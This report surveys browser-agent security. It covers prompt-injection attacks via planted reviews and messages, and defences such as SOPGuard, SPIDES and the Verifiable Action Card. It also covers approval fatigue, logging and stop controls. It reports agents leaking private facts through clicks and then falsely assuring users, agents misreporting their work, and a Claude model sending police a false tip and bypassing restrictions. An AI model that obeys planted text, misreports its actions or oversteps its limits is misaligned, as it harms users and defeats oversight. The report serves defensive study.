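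Just before the agent types the model number into the second shop's search box, SOPGuard compares the label with the second shop's origin. They differ, so it pauses the agent and shows a warning that names both sites, with buttons to approve or deny. The user approves, and the search goes ahead. If the planted review later leads the agent to try to post the address, SOPGuard warns the user again.

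This gives the user a chance to refuse, but the two warnings may look similar because both name the same pair of shops. A user who has just approved the first could easily approve the second, especially after many such prompts.

In SOPBench, SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to zero, with or without an attacker. The benchmark does not count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it, so the result shows that SOPGuard caught the transfers, but not that real users would deny the harmful ones. Planted text designed to mislead the labelling raised the violation rate slightly.

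BrowserOS completed about as many tasks with SOPGuard as without it, and tasks took between 2.07% and 5.79% longer. SOPGuard also needs extra model calls, which cost money. The labelling was accurate with the stronger models, GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3. The average overlap between SOPGuard's labels and human checkers' labels was at least 0.955 out of 1 with these models, even when the information came from ten sites. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did worse, and a missing label can let a leak through without a warning.

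### SPIDES and the source of each instruction

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, argue that the boundary between sites is the wrong thing to enforce. Their system, developed mainly at Microsoft, tracks whether information comes from a trusted source and who may read it. The user lists the sites they trust, and the operators of those sites label the parts of each page. If both kettle shops took part, the errand would go like this:

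1. The first shop labels the kettle's model number as trusted and public, and the user's address as readable only by the user and the shop.
2. When the agent opens the order page, the model sees the model number but gets a placeholder instead of the address.
3. The agent searches for the model number at the second shop. SPIDES allows this without a prompt, because nothing untrusted has influenced the agent.
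4. The second shop has labelled its customer reviews as untrusted, so the model sees only a placeholder there too and cannot follow the planted text.

This works less well when the user wants a kettle with good reviews. The agent can pass the reviews to a separate model that has no tools, but that model's answer also comes back as a placeholder. If the agent needs to read the answer to choose a kettle, it can reveal the answer. SPIDES treats everything the agent does afterwards as possibly influenced by a stranger, and the agent needs the user's approval even to put a kettle in the basket.

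Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on MicroNet, a set of 28 imitation websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. To make the test harsh, they assumed that a model obeyed any planted instructions that reached it. No attack succeeded against SPIDES with any of five models, while 53.2% to 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to SOPGuard, because half of the attacks aimed at an unauthorised action, such as a purchase, rather than a leak, and SOPGuard was never meant to stop those. But the test also exposed a weakness in any rule based only on sites. In one attack, a message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile on the same network. SOPGuard gave no warning, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES blocked it every time. Trail of Bits had carried out a similar attack on a real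 site, Instagram, where a direct message led an agent to reveal contact names and parts of other messages.

SOPGuard also asked for approval where none was needed. In one task, the agent had to compare a speaker's discount on a deal website with its usual price on a shopping search engine, which required carrying the product's name from one site to the other. SOPGuard interrupted all 25 runs, whereas SPIDES interrupted four.

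| | Google's origin sets | SOPGuard | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | Not published | None in the main SOPBench tests, 53.2–73.2% in MicroNet | None in MicroNet |
| Tasks completed | Not published | No reliable change | 67.1–86.1%, compared with about 58–91% without protection |
| Approvals per completed task in MicroNet | Not tested | 0.22 | 1.84 |
| Overhead | Not published | 2.07–5.79% more time, plus extra model calls | About twice the model cost |

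SPIDES's effect on usefulness depended on the model. Compared with an unprotected agent, an agent using SPIDES completed about 5 percentage points fewer tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, 11 points fewer with GPT-5.6 Terra, and about 9 points more with Claude Opus 5.5. The gain with Claude arose partly because Anthropic's safety filters had blocked some of the unprotected agent's answers when passwords were visible, and SPIDES's placeholders kept passwords out of the model's view. These figures assume that the user approves every legitimate request, and the figure of zero for attacks assumes that the user denies every harmful one.

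The main obstacle is that thousands of site operators would have to add labels to the real web and keep them correct, whereas the researchers wrote MicroNet's labels themselves. Zverev and colleagues compare this to the accessibility information that many sites already provide for screen readers. The comparison is a little optimistic, because a missing description inconveniences some visitors, while a wrong label could expose an address or let a planted instruction through.

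### Leaks without an attacker

All three defences mainly address information that the agent sends or instructions from strangers. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested a leak that involves neither. In its example, a user asks an agent to look up their role in a trade union's membership list and then register them for a community event. The event's website lets people register through one of several organisations, including the union, or without any organisation. Every option completes the registration, but if the agent clicks the union's option, the event's operator learns that the user is a member.

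The user had told the agent not to reveal their other accounts or personal details to any website. Agents that had read the membership list still clicked the matching organisation in 90.3% of sessions.

AgentTell contains 20 such scenarios, covering facts such as the user's job, subscription level and bank. Across six models, agents that had learned a private fact revealed it through their choices in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. When the user's private fact was different, agents chose the same option only 1.2% of the time, so chance or a preference for certain buttons does not explain the result.

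Agents rarely revealed the user's bank or health provider, but often revealed the user's occupation or subscription level. They may recognise a bank account as private more readily than a job title.

Agents often revealed information even after noting that they must not share it. In 18.1% of sessions, the agent noted this before reaching the second site, and in 56.7% of those sessions it then revealed the fact anyway. In about a third of the sessions with a leak, the agent afterwards told the user that it had disclosed nothing personal. For instance, Claude opened a help guide for the user's subscription plan and said it had used the plan's name only "internally".

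The agents may have understood "tell" to mean typing something out, and some users would be happy to register through their union. The false assurances are harder to excuse, because they remove the user's reason to check. The websites were simple imitations, and the agents kept their full history between sites, so the rates could be lower in products that summarise or delete that history.

Nobody appears to have tested the three defences on AgentTell, but their designs suggest that none would reliably catch this leak:

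- Google's sets would have to include the event website as a place where the agent can click. The User Alignment Critic might notice a conflict with the user's privacy request, but only if it worked out what the click revealed, which AgentTell's agents often failed to do.
- SOPGuard checks text that the agent is about to type. A click on the union's button contains no text, so it would probably cause no warning.
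- SPIDES would probably allow the click as well. It lets even private information go to another site if nothing untrusted has influenced the agent, on the assumption that the user wanted the transfer. Its placeholders would help only if the agent could finish the first task without learning which organisation the user belonged to.

### Useful work and the model's judgement

A strict enough rule would prevent the leak. Trail of Bits proposes listing every origin that has contributed to a conversation. If the list has one origin, the agent may send requests only to that origin, and if it has two or more, the agent may send none. An agent that had read the union's list could not open the event website, so it could not reveal the membership. But the rule would also stop the agent from registering the user or searching for the kettle at a second shop.

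Trail of Bits also suggests running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins. This would protect the order page because the agent couldn't open it unless the user logged in again in that browser.

Looser limits let the agent do more, but each depends on a model's judgement at some point. In Chrome, a model decides whether a new site is relevant to the task, and in SOPGuard, a model decides where a piece of text came from. SOPGuard could avoid relying on a model by assuming that everything the agent writes comes from every site it has visited, but Wang and colleagues found that this would cause many false alarms. SPIDES relies less on the model's judgement and more on site operators, and it asks the user for approval about eight times as often as SOPGuard.

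When two errands are unrelated, an easier precaution is for the agent to forget the first before starting the second. In AgentTell, agents that went to the second site without first reading anything private chose the general option in 87.2% of sessions, compared with 31.2% for agents that had read private information. A user can get some of this benefit by starting a new conversation for each errand, although Gemini and Comet also drew on earlier chats in the Washington tests. For the kettle, the user could type the model number into a new conversation and keep the address out of it.

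## Asking the user before a consequential action

Many protections in browser agents, including SOPGuard and SPIDES, end with a request for confirmation, which is the user's approval of one particular action just before the agent carries it out. Confirmation matters most for actions that are hard to undo, such as paying a bill, sending a message or deleting a file.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $180 to a plumber, Reed Plumbing, through a website. A confirmation request protects the user under four conditions:

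1. The risky action triggers a request. Otherwise the agent simply pays, and the user learns of any mistake from the bank statement.
2. The request describes the real action. Otherwise the user may approve $180 to Reed Plumbing while the form on the page pays somebody else.
3. The user reads the request and understands it. Otherwise an accurate request for $1,800 gets the same quick click as one for $180.
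4. The agent carries out the action that the user approved. Otherwise the payee can change after the click, or a single approval can cover a second payment.

The request works as intended only if all four conditions hold. If each held 90% of the time, independently, it would work about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

These failures have happened in real products. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, Comet entered the saved address and card details without asking and completed the purchase within seconds. In the ClaudeBleed attack, another extension could approve actions in the user's place.

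### What triggers a request

Google combines fixed rules with a model's judgement. Parker describes three triggers in Chrome, which would treat the plumber's bill differently:

| Trigger | How Chrome decides | Effect on the $180 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a sensitive site, such as a bank or a medical service | A fixed list of sites | A request only if the payment goes through a listed site |
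| Signing in with a saved password | A fixed rule | A request only if the user is logged out |
| Purchases, payments, messages and other consequential actions | Checks that include a model's judgement | Probably a request on any site, but the check can miss it |

Planted text cannot stop Chrome from applying the list of sites, but the list doesn't distinguish between actions on a site. Chrome asks the user before the agent opens a listed banking site, even if the agent only needs to read a balance. Nobody has filled in a payee or an amount at that point, so the request cannot describe the payment. If Reed Plumbing takes payments on its own small website, the list probably doesn't help at all.

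A model can recognise a payment on a site that Google has never listed, and it can wait to ask the user until the details are on the page, but it is less certain to pause when it should. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before such actions and that Google is still working on edge cases, but gives no figures for how often the agent fails to pause.

When the agent pauses, it may ask for permission or ask the user to complete the step. In Google's illustration, the agent puts a T-shirt in the basket and hands control to the user at the payment page. Completing the step takes the user longer than approving it, but it removes the risk of approving a payment that the agent has described wrongly, because the user works directly on the page. The user still has to check anything the agent has already filled in.

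### What a button says and what it does

An agent that asks for permission must describe the action, and the obvious source for that description is the label on the button it is about to press. The label is weak evidence of what the button does, because the page's author chose the text and the browser does not verify it. The effect of the click depends on where the surrounding form sends its data, what its fields contain (including hidden ones), and what code the page runs. Even among honest shops, a button marked "Continue" may lead to an order summary on one site and charge the card on another.

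A button can have a separate label for screen readers, and an agent that works from the accessibility tree may read that label instead of the one the user sees. A summary written by the model is not much safer, because the model has read the page and may repeat its wording. Iqbal argues that software should judge an element by its type and origin, not its text.

### The Verifiable Action Card

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in ordinary confirmation requests. Somebody who controls text on a page can make the request describe a harmless action while the agent performs a harmful one. The proposed defence borrows from hardware wallets, small devices that show payment details on their own screen so that an infected computer cannot misreport them.

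For the plumber's bill, the card would work roughly like this:

1. The agent's software keeps the user's typed instruction separate from everything that came from the page.
2. Just before the agent presses the payment button, ordinary program code inspects the button and its form. It reads the type of action, the destination site, the payee and the amount, without relying on the button's label or the model's summary.
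3. The code compares these details with the instruction. If the user named both the payee and the $180, it asks for a single tap. If the payee or amount does not appear in the instruction, or the user only asked the agent to read something, it marks the action as high risk.
4. The browser displays the details on a card in its own interface, where the web page cannot change or cover them. "Deny" is the most prominent button.
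5. If the user approves, the code records the payee and amount. It checks them again as the payment request leaves the browser. If either has changed, it stops the payment and shows the card again.

The check in step 5 ignores differences in spacing or capital letters, so only a different payee or sum stops the payment. Together, the steps are meant to ensure that the request is accurate and that the agent does what the user approved. They need no extra model calls.

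Irshad and colleagues built the card into a working browser and tested it on 24 tasks, 13 with an attack and 11 without. They compared it with no confirmation and with an ordinary request based on the button's label:

| | No confirmation | Ordinary confirmation | Verifiable Action Card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 78% | 72% | 0% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 80% | 77% | 78% |
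| Requests per legitimate task | 0 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Ordinary confirmation interrupted the user about as often as the card did but barely helped. The difference came from the information in the request.

However, a program stood in for the user. With ordinary confirmation, it refused an action only if the description contained an alarming verb that did not fit the task, whereas with the card it refused every action marked as high risk. The 0% therefore shows that the software flagged every attack that reached a consequential action, but the test did not measure whether real users would heed the warning.

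The sample was also small. The study had 293 runs across all conditions, 248 of them with two models, so the card probably faced about 40 attacks. With 40 independent attacks and no successes, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 7%.

The card never led the simulated user to refuse a legitimate action, but the legitimate tasks were easy to recognise. They either involved no outside payee or the user's instruction included the details. A user who says "pay this month's electricity bill" doesn't give an amount, so the card would mark a legitimate payment as high risk. Users who often see such warnings may stop taking them seriously.

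The software may also fail to recognise a consequential action. Under its published rules, it checks for form submissions, submit buttons and keyboard shortcuts for sending. Many sites instead use buttons that sit outside any form and run code when clicked, and the rules seem to miss these. Irshad and colleagues tested only one agent, which reads a page's underlying structure. An agent that clicks on positions in a screenshot would need a different way to recover the details.

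The card does not stop an agent from giving the user a false summary or leaking information in the address of a page it opens. It also does not protect a user whom a fraudster has persuaded to name the wrong account, because the payee then matches the user's instruction.

### Approval fatigue

An accurate request helps only if the user reads it. People who see many similar requests, nearly all harmless, tend to approve them without looking closely. This approval fatigue is better understood as a limit on attention than as carelessness.

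Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, explain why telling users to pay attention is unlikely to work. Users have to complete a task and supervise the agent at the same time. People also tend to accept even incorrect suggestions from a system, and to take mental shortcuts when they have too much to consider. The paper argues from earlier research and reports no new experiment.

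Two vendors of browser agents warned about frequent approval prompts in their 9 March 2026 responses to NIST's questions about agent security. Anthropic described "consent fatigue", in which users get used to clicking through prompts when an agent takes hundreds of actions in a session. Writing for Perplexity, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warned in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* that frequent prompts may lead users to approve requests without careful review. Both companies would benefit commercially from agents that interrupt less, but they were also admitting a weakness in a safeguard they rely on, which makes their warnings more credible.

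*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares two guards, programs that decide which of an agent's actions need a person's approval. One asks for approval five times a day and the other five hundred times. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second guard's reviewer may be clicking "Approve" automatically, so that guard may be less safe than it seems.

Turan modelled reviewers and did not test people. In the model, the probability that a reviewer catches a dangerous action is:

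*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Here *n* is the number of requests so far and *C* is the number a reviewer can handle before tiring. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, but the share caught falls to half by the 50th request and stays at a fifth from the 65th onwards. Under this formula, of the reviewers for the two guards, the one who sees five requests catches every dangerous action. The one who sees five hundred has about a 27% chance of catching a single dangerous request that is equally likely to come anywhere among them.

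But the guard that asks five times is safer only if the dangerous action is among the five. Turan studied this trade-off with 125 actions by coding agents, such as deleting files or releasing software. With *C* at 25, the safest guard sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When the guard sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through.

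The safest setting in this simulation still asked reviewers for approval often. The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, as Turan acknowledges, and nobody has fitted the formula to real people. It shows that asking about everything can be less safe than asking about most things, but a vendor cannot use it to determine how many requests are too many.

An attacker could also exploit fatigue by making an agent produce a stream of harmless requests before the harmful one. In Turan's simulation, a guard that asked about most routine actions let the harmful one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A more selective guard stopped it every time until the number of harmless actions reached about 100.

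### Fewer, better-chosen requests

Confirmation might still work if the agent asks less often and at better moments. Li and colleagues suggest asking only when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold the user sets. In Yan's experiment, however, most people who wrote their own rules chose "ask" for nearly everything. Anthropic favours showing the user a plan at the start, then asking again when the agent is uncertain or about to do something irreversible. Mitchell and colleagues would group related actions into one review and have software do the checks that need no human judgement. For the plumber's bill, software could compare the amount with the invoice, and the user would get one request showing the payee and total, instead of a request for each box on the form.

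Iqbal's experimental system, INTACT, provides the best evidence that an agent can ask the user less often. It asks only before acting on parts of a page that come from a company other than the site's owner, such as an embedded payment form. Iqbal planned one ordinary task on each of 1,091 real web pages, and this rule would have left 979 of the tasks uninterrupted.

Many of the remaining requests would have been of little use. Of the 112 interrupted tasks, 58 involved a cookie or privacy notice, and 22 involved the site's own second domain, which INTACT misclassified as another company's.

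The rule would also miss some serious risks. INTACT trusts a site's owner, so it would not have asked the user before buying from the fake Walmart shop. It also cannot distinguish a purchase from any other request to a site, which Iqbal leaves to separate software, so an agent would still need something like Google's model-based check. The tasks all began on sites' front pages, where people rarely pay for anything, although in a separate checkout example INTACT did hold back the payment until the user agreed.

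There is also some evidence that models ask more when a task is harder. Anthropic reports that Claude asks for clarification on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate in the simplest. Anthropic acknowledges that these questions may not come at the right moments.

Few studies have tested this with people, and their results are less encouraging. In Yan's experiment, an automatic reviewer reduced the number of prompts some participants saw, but they were no better at blocking overreach than participants who had to approve every action. However, the session was short, and even the larger number of prompts may have been too few to tire anyone.

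Mitchell and colleagues argue that better tools and clearer explanations help but won't solve the problem, because people rarely study explanations closely, explanations can be wrong, and no interface removes the strain of a long session. They also recommend breaks, training and rotating people between tasks. An employer could arrange this for staff who supervise agents all day, but someone using an agent at home to pay a plumber has no colleague to take over.

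Fixed limits are more useful when a user is tired, because they don't depend on the user's attention. Li and colleagues recommend limiting how often an agent can make financial transactions, with ordinary code enforcing the limit regardless of the model's output. Code could also cap the amount. With a limit of $200 a day, an $1,800 payment would fail even if the user approved it without reading it.

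## Watching, recording and stopping the agent

A user who gets no confirmation request, or approves one too quickly, may still catch a mistake by watching the agent or reading a record of its work. For example, the user might notice that the agent has picked the wrong address from their contacts while emailing Reed Plumbing about the $180 bill.

- The user sees the mistake if they are looking at the screen when the agent fills in the address and clicks "Send".
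- They understand it if they realise that the address belongs to somebody else.
- They can prevent it if they realise this before the click and have a control that stops the agent in time.
- They can reconstruct it if a record later shows who received the message.

Products often let users watch, record or stop an agent, but not do all three. A user watching a live view may see the agent click "Send" only as the message goes out, too late to stop it. With a detailed log, the user may be able to work out exactly what went wrong, but only afterwards.

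### Live views

Manus and Chrome both let the user watch the agent in the tab where it works. Manus users can also follow the task from a phone. According to 9to5Google, Chrome also makes the agent's tab glow and gives it a special icon, shows in the corner of the window when auto browse is active, and lists each step in the side panel.

Manus and Google advise users to watch their agents but also promote the freedom to do other things while the agents work. Manus advertises an agent that completes whole workflows "without continuous human supervision", but on the same page advises users to keep an eye on the tab during tasks with several steps. Google calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk" and warns that Chrome's safeguards aren't intended to replace it, but subscribers to its AI Ultra plan can request up to 200 tasks a day. If each took five minutes, watching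 them one after another would take nearly 17 hours.

Google's advice is more realistic for the tasks it singles out, such as those on financial, legal or medical sites. During other tasks, Chrome can notify the user when the agent needs help. These notifications work for a login page or a payment, but an agent that has mistaken one address for another would not send one, because it has not detected the mistake.

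OpenAI tried to make users watch the agent in its now-retired Atlas browser. *Agentic Browser Security*, a review by the security company Wiz, describes a "Watch Mode" that paused the agent if its tab was inactive. The agent could therefore run only while the tab was open in front of the user, though the user might not have been reading it.

### Who writes the record

Manus promises a log of every action and calls it a clear audit trail. It doesn't say who holds the log, what each entry contains or how long the log is kept. In the version that Mindgard examined, the commands came from Manus's servers, so the log may well be stored there too. An auditor would normally want a record that the audited party could not have written or altered alone.

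Chrome's agent describes each step in a work log as it works. Berschadski says this log includes the agent's "exact logic", but a model's explanation of its choice may not match what produced the choice. Chrome's browsing history marks the pages the agent visited, and the user's Gemini activity page keeps the chats.

| Record | Who produces it | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
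| Final summary | The model | What the agent believes or reports that it did | Mistakes the agent did not recognise or report |
| Chrome's work log | The agent, step by step | Actions and stated reasons | An action the agent described wrongly |
| Chrome's history | The browser | Pages the agent opened | What it typed or clicked there |
| Sent messages, receipts and bank statements | Other companies | Completed messages and payments | Information the agent only read |

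The browsing history is a useful check on the agent's report of what it did because the browser, not the model, records the visits. But Google makes both the browser and the model, so a user who distrusts the company needs evidence from elsewhere. For the plumber's bill, the bank statement would show the payee and amount whatever the agent reported. Even outside records have gaps. In the ClaudeBleed demonstration, LayerX's extension made Claude delete the email it had just sent.

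Agents sometimes misreport their own work. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 accounts of an agent handling a task in a way the user had not expected. In 679 of these, about one in ten, the agent had misreported its actions. One user, for example, found that an agent had reported the work as done but left the file unchanged. Most of the posts came from programming communities, and people tend to post about unusual experiences, so these figures don't show how often browser agents misreport. But AgentTell's agents also told users they had disclosed nothing personal when they had.

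Users' memories are a poor substitute for a record. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to recall a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations, and only 36 described a specific failure of the kind being studied. Together, those 36 mentioned 14 of the study's 23 types of failure. When participants then read short scenarios, each of the 23 types was recognised from experience by at least one person.

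The same participants rated the more serious types of failure as harder to notice. They were judging written scenarios, so their ratings don't measure what people notice in practice, and some failures may have seemed more serious because they were hidden. Still, a user who relies on noticing problems will probably notice a wrong shoe size before a leaked address.

Mittal and colleagues recommend giving users evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or a short video replay. A screenshot taken by the browser shows the page as it was, even if the agent describes it wrongly. But it also captures everything else on the page, including other people's emails, so giving users a better record can mean that the vendor keeps more private data.

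### Three studies of checking an agent's work

A complete record helps only if people can find the mistakes in it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system for supervising a browser agent. Magentic-UI shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, a live view and saved screenshots. The paper's three studies each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

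In the first study, people supervised three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in a shopping cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The result was still wrong in one of nine pizza attempts, five of ten recipe attempts and ten of twelve aquarium attempts.

The one failed pizza order shows the danger of relying on the agent's record. The participant had added two side dishes, and the log showed three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two items.

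In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but trusted it anyway. Participants found the full record long and repetitive, particularly when they returned to a task after doing something else.

The second study tested three shorter ways of presenting the record. People looked at finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was right. For each design, two of the agent's three answers were wrong.

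| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people saw | A diagram of the agent's steps | A written explanation linked to screenshots | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions |
| Accuracy when the agent was wrong | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Accuracy overall | 57% | 63% | 77% |
| Average time per task | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. This may be why the flowchart did worst, since an agent can take sensible steps and still misread a price in one of them. The specification directed people to the result and to choices the agent had made without asking, such as assuming the family wanted no guest passes. But each design was tested on its own tasks, so some of the difference may be because some questions were easier.

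For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the full record and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary Magentic-UI record. Half of the answers were wrong.

People judged 77.1% of answers correctly with the new interface and 72.9% with the ordinary record, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each. They identified wrong answers faster with the new interface, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. However, when they missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

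The study was too small to measure these effects precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the increase in confidence starts at about zero. Participants could also search the web and do the task themselves, which many people would not bother to do at home, so the two interfaces may have differed less in accuracy than they would in ordinary use.

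Confidence may have increased because a neater display can make a false record more convincing. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick. A vendor could reduce this problem by basing the ticks on something else, such as the contents of the shopping cart.

### Watching while the agent acts

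Reviewing an agent's work after it finishes cannot prevent an unwanted purchase. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested supervision during the task on web pages with deceptive designs. These designs push visitors into choices they might not otherwise make, for example by ticking a consent box in advance or hiding a charge in small print.

Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on eight others by watching a recording of it that they could pause. Letting the recording continue counted as approval, and skipping the rest counted as disagreement.

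Tang and colleagues report that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their detailed results show that people avoided the deceptive design more often as supervisors in only ten. In another four, everybody avoided it with or without the agent. In the remaining two, people did worse as supervisors. For example, when a site forced visitors to register, 40% of people working alone avoided the deceptive design, compared with 25% of supervisors.

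The largest gain was on a page with preselected settings, where avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. Operator probably contributed to this gain, because in an earlier test without supervisors it had stopped to ask the user during the same task. The study compared people working alone with people working with a fairly cautious agent, so it doesn't isolate the effect of watching.

Supervisors often avoided a trap they had not identified because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This is a good habit, but supervisors in the study lost little by stopping. Somebody who needs a train ticket that evening may be less willing to abandon the purchase.

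Watching the agent also narrowed people's attention. Supervisors reported noticing no deceptive design in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Eight said they switched between its written plan and the moving page, and often missed actions on the page.

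Some actions happen too fast for the user to react, even if they are watching. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, observed 20 computer science students using OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that runs on the user's computer. The students could see its actions in a chat window and a terminal. One of the five tasks was to email a professor, and the agent sent the message without showing a preview.

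All 20 students raised concerns that the agent did not ask for confirmation. They rated how much they wanted it to ask first on a five-point scale, and the average was 4.65 for the email task and no more than 2.85 for any other task. Many were still satisfied with what the agent had written.

Pochampally and colleagues conclude that watching the agent and reacting failed to prevent an unauthorised email. Whether the email was unauthorised is debatable, because the assignment was to send it and at least one student had told the agent to do so. That student still thought the agent should have paused for a review. The study did not measure whether anyone tried to stop the email, so it is better evidence that people want a preview than that careful watching fails. But the students' complaint makes sense, because an agent that writes and sends an email in one uninterrupted run gives the user no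 chance to review the draft before it reaches the professor.

In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised to find that OpenClaw had also saved a file. This action was harmless and easy to reverse, so a clear log entry would probably have been enough.

### What stopping the agent stops

The user can stop the current task, revoke the agent's access to the browser, or end the login session the agent was using. Vendors explain how to stop a task better than they explain the other two.

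| What the user wants to do | Manus Browser Operator | Gemini in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Pause and take over | Click into the task's tab | Click "Take over task", and later "Give back task" |
| Stop the task | Close the tab | Click "Stop" or close the tab, with an exception for Gemini Spark |
| Disconnect the agent from the browser | A "My Browser" switch connects it, but Manus doesn't document what switching it off does to an open connection | Switch off "Let Gemini browse for you"; the effect on a task already running is undocumented |
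| Remove the software | Remove the extension; the effect on stored logs and page content is undocumented | The agent is part of Chrome |
| End website sessions | Undocumented | Deleting a sign-in permission prevents later sign-ins; the effect on a session already open is undocumented |

Clicking "Stop" in the Chrome side panel may not end a task run by Gemini Spark, a Google agent that can work through the user's own Chrome or through a remote browser on Google's machines. Google says that Gemini then "tries to figure out the next steps to continue your task". It may move to the remote browser, use a different tool or give up. To cancel the task completely, the user has to click a separate "Stop" button in Spark's text box.

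This design is sensible for a user who only wants their browser back, but poor for one who has just seen the agent do something alarming, because a button marked "Stop" should end the work. Shutting the laptop may not end it either, since Spark can continue in the remote browser. There, the user has some protection because when a site requires a login, the task pauses until the user takes over.

Closing a Manus task's tab may leave the extension connected to the server. Removing the extension should end the connection, because Chrome then stops running the extension's code. Removal would not necessarily affect Manus's cloud browser, which can have its own saved logins, or delete screenshots that Manus has already received.

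Removing an agent also leaves the user logged in to websites until each session expires or the user signs out. If somebody has copied a login cookie, as Mindgard did in its test of the early Manus extension, the copy could keep working after the user removes the extension. Many sites let users sign out on all devices, which is usually the best way to make copied cookies useless. But an agent that still has permission to use a saved password may be able to sign in again.

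None of these controls reverses an action. If the user clicks "Stop" just after the agent has clicked "Pay", the payment request has already left the browser and the user has to contact Reed Plumbing or the bank. Stopping halfway can also leave the user with a booked flight but no hotel. A useful stop button would therefore show what the agent had completed and what it had left unfinished. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first participants wanted something similar, so that they could return to the step that went wrong, change it and continue.

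### When the vendor is the one watching

The vendor, as well as the user, can supervise an agent. It can examine the records of many tasks and may recognise a problem that no single user would see. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken several unintended actions on real websites during its own evaluations and internal use. The incidents did not involve customers using Claude in Chrome, but they show how a well-equipped vendor monitored its own agents.

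The best-known case began on 18 July. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude wrote that it remembered seeing someone matching the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

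According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Anthropic's instructions to the model banned logins, new accounts, purchases, the use of personal data and destructive submissions, but not forms in general. A list of prohibited actions will usually miss something. Software that paused before every form submission would have caught this case even if nobody had foreseen a police tip page. Google aims to have Chrome get the user's confirmation for certain actions, including web forms.

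Claude's false murder tip to the Philadelphia police went to spam and never reached investigators. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", although nearly 12 weeks passed between the tip and Anthropic's notice. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) also reports their criticism.

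Anthropic could reconstruct the incident in detail, including the instructions and the exact words of the tip. But the record did not lead anyone to detect the incident promptly. The false information did not reach the police because of the spam filter, which Anthropic did not control. A vendor monitoring millions of customers' tasks would have far more records to search, and privacy rules might limit how much staff could read.

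In another case, Claude submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped first. Bot Mutiny also reports that Claude models exploited software flaws on outside servers and bypassed restrictions to reach paid data. Anthropic described most of the incidents as "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

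Persistence makes an agent particularly hard to supervise because the agent may leave the route that the user or vendor expected to watch. It also makes a detailed plan a less reliable guide to what will happen. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". It notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

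### What employers can log or block

Employers can supervise agents on work computers, and they have stronger reasons to do so than most individuals, since one employee's agent may have access to thousands of customers' records. In August 2026, Berschadski, who manages Google's browser for businesses, described three kinds of control in it:

- Data-loss rules look for confidential material and can block an unauthorised attempt to send it to a public AI service.
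- Access rules apply to the agent as well as the employee, so an employee who may not export a customer list cannot have an agent export it.
- Extension controls let administrators manage permissions and see warning signs, which can help prevent an extension from copying page content without authorisation.

These controls work even if the employee is not watching. However, the access rules let the agent do anything the employee can do. A sales manager's agent may be allowed to open every customer record, for example, and could email the wrong one to a stranger. The data-loss rules might catch that email if they detect the record in it.

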